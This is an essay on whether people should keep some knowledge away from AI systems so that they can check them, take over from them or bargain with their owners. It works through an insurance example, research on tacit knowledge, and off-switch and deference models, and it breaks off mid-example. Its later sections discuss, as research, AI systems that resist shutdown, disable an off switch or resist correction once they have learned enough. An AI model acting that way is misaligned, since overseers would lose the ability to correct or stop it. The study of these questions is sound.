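# Keeping some knowledge only with people as a safeguard when AI does the work

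## What does it mean to reserve knowledge for people, and what is it supposed to protect?

Reserved knowledge is knowledge that people deliberately keep out of the records, instructions and training data available to AI systems. The idea comes up when AI systems take over most of the work in an office, a hospital or a laboratory and a few people stay on to supervise. Keeping some of what only they know to themselves might let those people catch the systems' mistakes, take over when the systems fail, or keep some influence over the systems' owners. The drawback is that the systems can't use that knowledge in their work.

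A hypothetical insurer illustrates the choice between giving knowledge to AI and keeping it with people. The company settles 10,000 claims a day using AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. Twelve experienced assessors supervise the agents. Over the years, they have learned to spot signs of a bad claim, such as a suspiciously neat list of losses after a burglary or a repair estimate dated before the garage could have looked at the car. The company now asks them to write all of this down so that the agents can use it.

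The request is reasonable. At ten minutes a claim, twelve assessors working eight hours can properly read 576 claims, a little under 6% of the day's 10,000. If the agents wrongly paid 100 bad claims a day, assessors who picked claims at random and never made a mistake would find about six of them, whereas the agents could apply a written rule to every claim. But once the agents apply the assessors' rules, the assessors have less knowledge that the agents lack, so they are less able to check the agents' work, and the company has one less reason to employ them.

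### The terms

Explicit knowledge is what people can state in words or numbers, such as the date on a repair estimate and why it matters. Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words, as when an assessor hears something wrong in a claimant's voice but cannot say what. Unlike tacit knowledge, reserved knowledge is kept back by choice. The rule about repair estimates is explicit because it can be stated in a sentence, and it becomes reserved only if the assessor decides to leave it out of the manual. Codifying know-how means turning it into documents, data or a trained model that works without the person.

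Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the worry to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when most needed. They argue that supervising AI agents also wears down the supervisor. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, criticize current regulations for assuming that people can oversee AI without providing a way to develop that ability. "Deskilling" can also describe a change in jobs. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, applies the term to travel agents who would lose complex planning work to AI but still buy tickets and collect payments.

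Complementarity is the case where people and an AI system together decide better than either does alone. A pair that beats the person but not the machine doesn't qualify. If an assessor overrules the agents on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right about four, the joint result is worse than the agents' own. A weaker and more common finding is that expertise helps people direct a machine. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more domain expertise a person brought, the more work Claude did per instruction. That is a reason to keep experts around, but it doesn't establish complementarity, which would require comparing the pair's results with what the person and the machine each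 achieve alone.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work they depended on. It can happen without AI rebelling or malfunctioning. For example, an insurer that needs 500 assessors has to listen to them about how it treats claimants. If it needs only twelve, it can listen less, and if it needs none, it can do as it likes.

### Three kinds of reserve and three purposes

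The assessors might keep back three kinds of knowledge. The first is practised skill, the ability to settle a claim unaided, which lasts only while they keep settling claims. The second is withheld information, the facts or inputs that people have but do not give to the AI system. The third is unwritten judgment, the rules of thumb and ways of weighing a case that the assessors deliberately leave undocumented.

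They might have three purposes in doing so. Checking means finding the agents' errors and correcting them. Fallback means doing the work when the agents cannot. Bargaining power means that the company has to take the assessors' wishes into account because it would lose something without them. Each kind of reserve can serve each purpose, at least on paper:

| | Checking | Fallback | Bargaining power |
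|---|---|---|---|
| **Practised skill** | Assessors settle a sample of claims themselves, then compare their answers with the agents'. | The agents go down for a week and the assessors settle the urgent claims by hand. | The company cannot ride out an outage without the assessors, so their threat to leave carries weight. |
| **Withheld information** | Assessors plant fake claims among the real ones and see whether the agents pay them. | Assessors keep a paper list of trusted garages and doctors, which a fault in the agents' records cannot corrupt. | Only the assessors know which garages pad their bills. |
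| **Unwritten judgment** | An assessor stops a payment that satisfies every written rule because the story is too tidy. | A new kind of flood damage defeats the agents, and the assessors weigh the claims by feel. | The company cannot train replacements from the manual, because the best rules are not in it. |

Each purpose in the table depends on something different. Fallback requires that people have the knowledge, whether or not the agents have it too. An assessor who writes down everything she does is as good a fallback as before, provided she keeps in practice. Bargaining power requires that nobody else has the knowledge, so a manual the agents can read would destroy it. Checking depends on secrecy only in some cases. The planted claims work only while the agents cannot tell them from real ones, but an assessor can catch an arithmetical error using only knowledge the agents also have.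 An argument for secrecy that is persuasive for bargaining power may therefore have no force for fallback.

Research on oversight covers only part of this table. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. In handover (fallback in the table), people take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection (checking), they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy (complementarity), they intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, well enough that people and AI together outperform either alone. Bargaining power has no counterpart in this scheme because the paper defines oversight by its goal of mitigating the risks of an AI system. Bargaining power concerns who gets their way among people, so the assessors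 could win excellent terms from the company without preventing a single wrong payment.

### What makes oversight meaningful

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) examined what effective oversight requires, and treated "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

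Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Merely watching does not qualify, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Knowledge cannot supply this power, because the company has to grant it, but practised skill can make it easier to use. If nobody at the insurer can settle a claim by hand, halting the agents means that no claimant gets paid, so an assessor will hesitate to do it. Bargaining power could also help indirectly, if assessors whom the company cannot replace use their position to insist on a veto.

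Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand: what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would do. Reserved knowledge can help most here. Sterz and colleagues say domain expertise improves epistemic access, because a physician with long experience of a disease is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis. They also list independent thinking. A person who has already seen the machine's answer tends to notice the evidence that fits it, and one remedy is to show her the answer only after she has reached her own.

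Neither of these points calls for secrecy. The physician's expertise helps her whether or not the machine shares it, and delaying the machine's answer keeps it from swaying her even if it knows everything she knows. The need for expert overseers justifies keeping their expertise from the machine only if we add a further premise. One possible premise is that a machine trained on the assessors' rules will share their blind spots, so that neither can catch the other's mistakes. Another is that fraudsters, or the agents themselves, will learn to satisfy any rule they can read. Both premises are about how machines and people behave, so they need evidence. Besides, much of epistemic access is knowledge of the agents, which private know-how about burglary claims doesn't provide.

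Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Assessors who settle some claims themselves are probably more likely to stay alert than assessors who only approve, so practised skill may help with attention, but keeping a list secret will not.

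Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to do the job properly, and reserving knowledge for them may weaken those intentions. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers in badly designed jobs who override a system's outputs to feel needed. An assessor whose salary depends on the agents needing her has a stronger motive, because she gains when they go wrong and whenever she leaves a rule out of the manual. Bargaining power can therefore make checking worse, even when both rest on the same knowledge held by the same person.

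The conditions also depend on one another. In the drone experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These results reflect how participants felt, not what they knew, but they suggest that an assessor with extensive private expertise and no real authority may stop seeing herself as knowledgeable. Gaube and colleagues consider this sort of arrangement the most serious danger of poorly designed oversight. In it, people are responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, and everyone else believes that a human is in control.

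### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

The AI companies' own laboratories, which publish some of the most detailed figures, have already gone well past having twelve people oversee 10,000 decisions a day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. A Reuters story, which KSL ran as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that by Anthropic's estimate Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked alongside people on more than 90%. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work measured.

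About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it made more than a billion of these decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A person reading one decision a second, without sleep, would need more than thirty years to read a billion. Screening on that scale has to be largely automatic, and people can contribute only by choosing what to look at.

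OpenAI's figures are more uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of research tasks unaided when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, citing OpenAI's November account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention over the six months before OpenAI's September report. In that report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still choose what to work on and which findings deserve following up, and that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

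METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, with about 80% of the current acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to an insurer or a hospital.

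METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses a real case of withheld information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This preserved the company's advantage over its rivals, but outsiders got METR's main conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, which makes the conclusions harder to check.

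### Two answers

Few people have explicitly defended the full proposal, which is that workers should deliberately keep know-how from AI systems so that they can check the systems, stand in for them and bargain with their owners. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's case for tacit knowledge comes close to the part about bargaining power. The rest is pieced together from several literatures, most of which address other questions: work on tacit knowledge, formal models of when a machine has reason to leave a decision to a person, trials of people and algorithms deciding together, studies of skill loss, the history of workers who kept their methods to themselves, and the argument about gradual disempowerment.

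Supporters of the reserve can argue that a checker who has only the information available to the machine will mostly repeat its verdict, so some knowledge has to be kept out of the machine. They can also argue that institutions look after the people they need, and that the assessors can start now, without a new law or a technical advance.

Those who find the safeguard fragile can argue that the twelve people who hold the knowledge will forget, retire and die, that nobody can test a rule its owner won't state, and that the agents may work out the rule from past decisions anyway. They can also argue that authority, regular practice and well-guarded test cases provide the real protection, and that most of what the assessors know would be more useful in the manual.

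## Which human knowledge can a machine not acquire?

Whether the insurer's agents could work out an assessor's private rule depends on what kind of knowledge the rule is and on what the company has recorded. Even if an assessor won't explain why she refused a claim, the claim and the refusal are still in the files. Most of the classic writing on unspoken knowledge dates from when computers could do only what programmers had spelled out for them. Its account of the kinds of knowledge has held up rather well, but some of its conclusions about machines have not.

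### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, opened his 1960s book *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He wrote that people can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work in this tradition, points out that the remark is ambiguous. It could mean that people cannot put everything they know into words at any one time, or that some of it can never be put into words. If Polanyi meant only the first, a patient interviewer would eventually get all of it.

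Polanyi also worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α the angle of lean. Nobody rides by computing this, but the sociologist Harry Collins has observed that a robot with quick enough reactions might. So a rider's inability to state the rule doesn't stop someone else from finding it and building a machine that follows it.

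Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid for social reasons, such as secrecy or not realising what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bound to the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by taking part. In one of his examples, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be takes collective knowledge. Most real skills mix all three kinds, which is one reason people took so long to separate them.

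Relational knowledge fails to transfer only because nobody has put it into words. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that no scientist had succeeded from written sources alone. Collins and Thorne (2026) describe one missing piece in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, often without knowing why it mattered. Physicists later explained the difference by the lead's inductance and wrote it down. Any piece of relational knowledge can be written down in this way, but new pieces keep appearing as long as people build new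 things.

People cannot put their somatic knowledge into words, but this limit may come from the human body and have little to do with the task. Skilled typists rely on a feel for the keyboard and slow down when they think about the keys, but a machine can type without that feel. Collective knowledge is harder for a machine to acquire because the right action depends on the setting, which keeps changing. Collins says collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that he is not making a prophecy.

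*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins repeatedly shifts from what a person knows to what the task requires. If nobody understood why short leads worked, it is odd to say that anybody knew it. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but an employer mostly cares about the task, and the case of the laser builders shows that a successful practice can spread by imitation even when neither the person copying it nor the person being copied understands it.

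People can choose to withhold only knowledge they could otherwise have passed on. Collins uses "tacit" broadly enough to include secrets, so an assessor's private list of dishonest garages counts as relational knowledge, the kind he thinks is easiest to make explicit. Her sense of when a story is too tidy is probably collective in part, so she could not have written all of it down anyway, and her decision to leave it out of the manual adds little protection.

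### Polanyi's paradox

A conventional computer program follows rules, so a programmer cannot write one for a task if the people who do it cannot state its rules. The economist David Autor named this problem "Polanyi's paradox." *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) starts its account with the Jacquard loom of 1801, an early machine that also processed symbols by following rules. The paradox explained why computers took over bookkeeping and data entry long before they could write a tactful email.

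Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into code. According to *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), these systems failed tests designed to expose tacit knowledge, such as knowing when it is legitimate to break a rule.

Machine learning weakened the paradox because a learning system infers its own instructions from examples, so nobody has to explain anything in an interview. The system needs recordings of what people did, and usually some sign of which attempts went well. Collins, who spent decades criticising AI on these grounds, now writes that neural networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation than older programs did. He still thinks they lack the early upbringing in which children learn the difference between truth and lies. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large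 Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a technical sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.

Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* holds that AI can still use tacit knowledge only after someone has put it into words. The commentary draws on a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work. In the vocational training trials, differences in design and context explained about 30% of the variation in results, and the commentary suggests that the unspoken skill of the people running the programmes explains some of the rest. This is a guess, since measurement error and missing variables could also explain it. Even if the guess is right, a machine might not need the skill put into words, because it might be able to learn it from recordings of good practitioners at work.

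### The call-centre study

The best evidence on that point comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The workers answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The company gave a growing number of them an assistant built on a GPT language model, mainly over the autumn and winter of 2020–21. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. They had also flagged the conversations of top performers, without anyone having to explain what made those workers good.

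Workers received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their output with changes among colleagues who did not yet have it. Across 3 million chats, access to the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, from about two. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers with the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience.

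Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the rollout was not random, but a small pilot that assigned workers at random showed effects of similar size. A more serious doubt is whether the tool spread tacit skill or just helped workers look things up faster, since it also linked to the company's technical documentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that it spread tacit skill. After the tool arrived, the less skilled workers' messages came to resemble those of the more skilled. The best workers did not gain, which also fits, as the tool would have been giving them their own habits back as advice. The study does not measure how much of the 15% gain came from each source, but at least some of it probably came from the experts' way of working.

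This means the assessors can't keep their judgment out of an AI system just by leaving it unwritten. A top support worker's recorded chats revealed her skill, and refusing to write a manual would not have prevented that. The assessors would also have to keep their decisions off the record, which is much more to ask of an insurer than leaving a page out of the manual.

The transfer had limits. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and the tool offered none when it had too little training data for the situation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also worry about later versions of the tool. The best workers' chats were still used as training data, but these workers followed more and more of the suggestions, even though their own replies had been slightly better. If they stop writing original answers, the next model will have less to learn from when the product changes.

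### Copying and bypassing

The call-centre assistant needed skilled people to copy from, but a machine can also reach the same result without using their knowledge. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, argued that chess grandmasters take in the whole board in a way no calculating program could match, and predicted that no computer would ever beat one. As Collins tells it, the programs won by calculating a little further ahead than before, which surprised everyone. Later systems learned by playing millions of games against themselves. Grandmasters would still have lost if they had kept their feel for the board secret.

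AI has now solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization. The system presumably drew on a great deal of mathematics that people had written down, but no mathematician had a disproof, written or unwritten, that it could have copied.

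A machine can bypass the expert only if it has a way to tell success from failure without asking them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, exempt mathematics from their scepticism about autonomous AI science for this reason. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, either accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. For a new material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and the result may still need interpreting.

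Insurance poses a different problem, because the company gets no signal when its AI agents pay a fraudulent claim and nobody notices. If it trains the agents on human assessors' verdicts, they will copy the assessors, including their mistakes. But the company could pick 1,000 paid claims at random and have investigators check each one thoroughly, using site visits and bank records. The findings would depend little on the assessors' rules, and the agents could learn from them to spot signs of fraud that no assessor has ever noticed.

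At best, secrecy stops machines from copying an assessor's rules. It doesn't stop them from bypassing those rules, so she can lose her bargaining power even while the rules stay secret. She is still useful as a fallback, and checking might even improve, since agents that learned by another route may not share her blind spots.

### Hayek's man on the spot

An older argument that some knowledge has to stay with particular people comes from Hayek's (1945) *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which opposed central economic planning. Hayek granted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that no central authority could have knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, spare stock in a warehouse or a ship about to sail half empty. Such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date. They are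 also lost in statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions depending on these facts must be left to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

AI agents weaken the part of the argument about statistics. A planner in 1945 had to work from totals, but an agent can read every repair estimate and every email from a garage for all 10,000 claims. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise information so that people can coordinate on a large scale. But an agent can read only what a person or sensor has entered. An assessor who drove past a flooded street this morning knows something that may not reach the files until the afternoon. That advantage lasts only a few hours, so she has to keep going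 out to renew it.

Once agents do the work, they are also likely to see new kinds of cases before people do. If a new kind of fraud turned up in one claim a day, the agents would handle it on the first day, while twelve assessors reading 576 random claims a day would come across it about once every 17 days. The agents might not recognise it, but they now get most of the daily contact with cases that used to keep the assessors' knowledge up to date.

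Hayek wanted society to make the fullest use of what scattered people know, and he thought this required leaving decisions to them or securing their active cooperation. That is a good argument for giving the assessors authority over cases they know first-hand, but it doesn't support withholding knowledge, such as what they know about the flooded street.

### The unwritten laboratory

The case that machines lack some human knowledge looks strongest on paper in laboratory work. Bisht and colleagues use the example of the search for solid electrolytes, the materials that carry ions inside a solid-state battery. The published record leaves out which recipes regularly produce unwanted by-products, which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample, and which materials several groups tried and quietly dropped. Giving a model a search tool doesn't fix this, because the tool can find only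 what somebody wrote down. Bisht and colleagues grant that AI systems are useful collaborators and have proposed a drug candidate for an eye disease. In the examples they discuss, though, people specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success.

They also cite a result that makes the gap look less permanent. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and it did better than experienced chemists at selecting trials to find conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. At least some of the missing knowledge was therefore in records of failed work. In Collins's terms this knowledge was relational, and a laboratory that logs every failed run will routinely make it available to machines.

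The shared judgment of a research community is harder for a machine to acquire. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They recognised it as fringe science and didn't follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the citations were confined to a small circle, and they considered attacks on relativity out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments by talking in small closed groups, and that language models are not included in these conversations.

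A citation database could supply some of this knowledge, though Collins and Thorne reply that a purely statistical filter would discard the rare good idea along with the bad ones. They concede that models could take in speech, and that one might join an expert group and learn from its conversation. Expert groups are also less closed than they were. At Anthropic, Claude already works alongside people on most of the AI research and is included in much of their informal talk about the work.

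In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also gave 20 language models a post-apocalyptic version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle with a car in one box and goats in two others. All 20 gave the textbook advice for winning the car. The ten people whose answers they kept all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. This is thin evidence about the systems of late 2026. The models are old, the human sample is tiny, and Collins and Thorne themselves expected models to handle the puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it. Their more lasting claim is that new questions nobody has written about will keep turning up. That seems right, but it favours people only if they can answer such questions better than machines can, and the proofs of 2026 show that a machine can sometimes answer them first.

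### People's own aims

Hayek wrote of resources serving "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". For example, a claimant whose kitchen has burned down may prefer a small payment this week to a larger one in spring. An agent with records of thousands of similar claimants might predict this, perhaps better than an assessor would, or it could ask her. Sometimes, though, she hasn't decided yet, and she has no settled preference for the agent to learn until she has thought it over.

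Organisations are often in the same position. The insurer has to decide how many honest claimants it is prepared to refuse in order to stop one fraud. Past decisions show what the company used to accept, but they cannot settle what it should accept now. Bisht and colleagues make a similar point about batteries, where people choose whether to favour conductivity over recyclability and the AI system inherits their choice. That describes who decides at present, and doesn't show that a model would choose badly. A machine may come to predict people's choices very well, so this last kind of knowledge stays with people mostly because they have the authority to choose.

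Keeping people's wishes secret from an AI system rarely helps, because the system can't do what they want without knowing what it is. The exception is bargaining, where an insurance claimant would be foolish to tell the insurer's agent the lowest offer she would take.

The table lists the obstacles to transferring each kind of knowledge to a machine and how long they seem likely to last.

| Kind of knowledge | What blocks transfer | How durable the block looks |
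|---|---|---|
| **Secrets and things nobody thought to mention (relational)** | Nobody has said it. | Weak if the knowledge shapes recorded decisions, stronger if it leaves no trace. |
| **Bodily skill (somatic)** | The person cannot say it, and text does not capture it. | Depends on sensors and machinery. A machine may not need the human technique. |
| **Shared standards and judgment (collective)** | People learn it by taking part, and it changes with the group. | Moderate, and weaker where AI systems join the group's daily exchanges. |
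| **Circumstances of time and place** | It goes out of date before anyone records it. | Hours or days for any one fact. Only those still on the spot can renew it. |
| **Laboratory know-how and failed experiments** | Papers leave it out, and experiments give slow feedback. | Weak where laboratories log their failures, stronger where results are slow and hard to interpret. |
| **People's own aims** | They may not have made up their minds. | Prediction may improve, but the choice stays with people while they have the authority to make it. |

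## Does knowing something the AI does not know give it a reason to defer?

If the assessors manage to keep something from the insurer's agents, such as which garages pad their bills, they might hope that the agents will leave more decisions to them. An AI system defers when it leaves a decision to a person though it could act by itself. Researchers have used a few related mathematical models to study when a system built to serve people would have reason to defer. In these models, a person's private knowledge gives the system a reason to defer, but that reason weakens as the system learns, and keeping the system ignorant sometimes makes it defer less.

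### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because, in Stuart Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a machine unsure of its goal would behave differently. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a human and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but can only estimate U.

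Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the insurer's agents is considering an unusual claim. Paying it is worth +10 to the company if the claim is honest and −10 if it is fraudulent, and not paying is worth 0. The agent thinks the claim is honest with probability 0.6. If it pays without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks an assessor who knows the truth, she approves the claim only if it is honest, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking adds 4 because it avoids the expected loss from fraud, 0.4 × 10.

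Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a human who always chooses correctly. The robot's gain from waiting, which they call Δ, is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the expected benefit from the good cases, and the second is the expected loss from the bad ones. In the example they are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

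The gain can be very small, though. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses Russell's example of an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. If the assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant still has a reason to ask, but that reason would disappear if it misheard her yes or no slightly more than 1% of the time.

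For the robot to have a reason to defer, the human's answer also has to depend on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by following its own best guess. An assessor who approves claims without reading them therefore gives the agents no reason to wait for her. If the twelve assessors had to sign off all 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day, they would have about 35 seconds per claim.

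### When the AI can predict the answer

The agent could study the assessors' past decisions until it can tell honest claims from fraudulent ones with 95% accuracy. Acting on its own prediction would then be worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5. Asking would still be worth 6, so the assessor's private knowledge would add only 0.5, or 0.1 if the agent's accuracy reached 99%.

Assessors also make mistakes. If the assessor is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the agent's errors, always asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.0, which is less than the agent achieves alone. Asking her only about some claims wouldn't help, because her answer should never change the agent's decision. A claim the agent expected to be honest would still be honest about three times in four if she objected to it, and one it expected to be fraudulent would still be fraudulent more often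 than not if she vouched for it. If her error rate were 5%, the agent should pay the claims it expects to be honest and ask her about the rest.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem of human error with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

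Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait for her decision, but only to the extent that her approval tracks the action's real value. The loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random counts against waiting.

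A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a repeated interaction in which a human gives a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. They prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, and does better unless she never errs. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

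The assessors therefore reveal their private knowledge by applying it. After an assessor refuses a few bills from one garage, the agents may not need to ask about the next one. An assessor could keep the list secret for longer by never acting on it, but then the list would not stop any bad payments.

### Fully updated deference

The most influential objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply from MIRI, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. If an AI defers only because people know something it doesn't, it will have no reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them. An AI that foresees this may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act.

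Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from how the human uses the switch. They write that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The insurer's agents have such a source in the company's files.

A defender of the approach can reply that this is harmless if the AI has learned correctly, because an agent that knows everything the assessor knows and wants what the company wants will pay the right claims without her. The danger is an AI that has finished learning and is confident but wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It might ask people which colour they prefer, but it would have no reason to ask whether they wanted paperclips.

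If an AI starts from a set of possibilities that leaves out the truth, more evidence won't necessarily correct it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an AI with mistaken starting beliefs about people's values or rationality can keep resisting correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model omits something the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant factors. They also suggest that, with one common estimation method, the robot should nearly always follow the human's first order, so if it calculates that it shouldn't, its model is probably missing something.

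If the assessors withhold a fact, such as which garages are dishonest, the agents can at least account for not knowing it and ask about it. But they may not know there is anything to ask about when the assessors leave part of their judgment unwritten. Suppose assessors quietly settle small claims from recently bereaved people without demanding receipts. Agents that consider only fraud and cost would count these payments as errors and learn to give the assessors' opinions less weight.

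### When each side knows something

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unrealistic for an agent that has read every file in the company. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each player some private information. The players still want the same thing, and the human is still perfectly rational.

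In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code (for 1.0) or modern code (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

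| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the human learns nothing about the code from the request. She should refuse on version 1.0, since +3 and −5 average to a loss, and agree on version 2.0, since −1 and +5 average to a gain. The expected payoff across both versions is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

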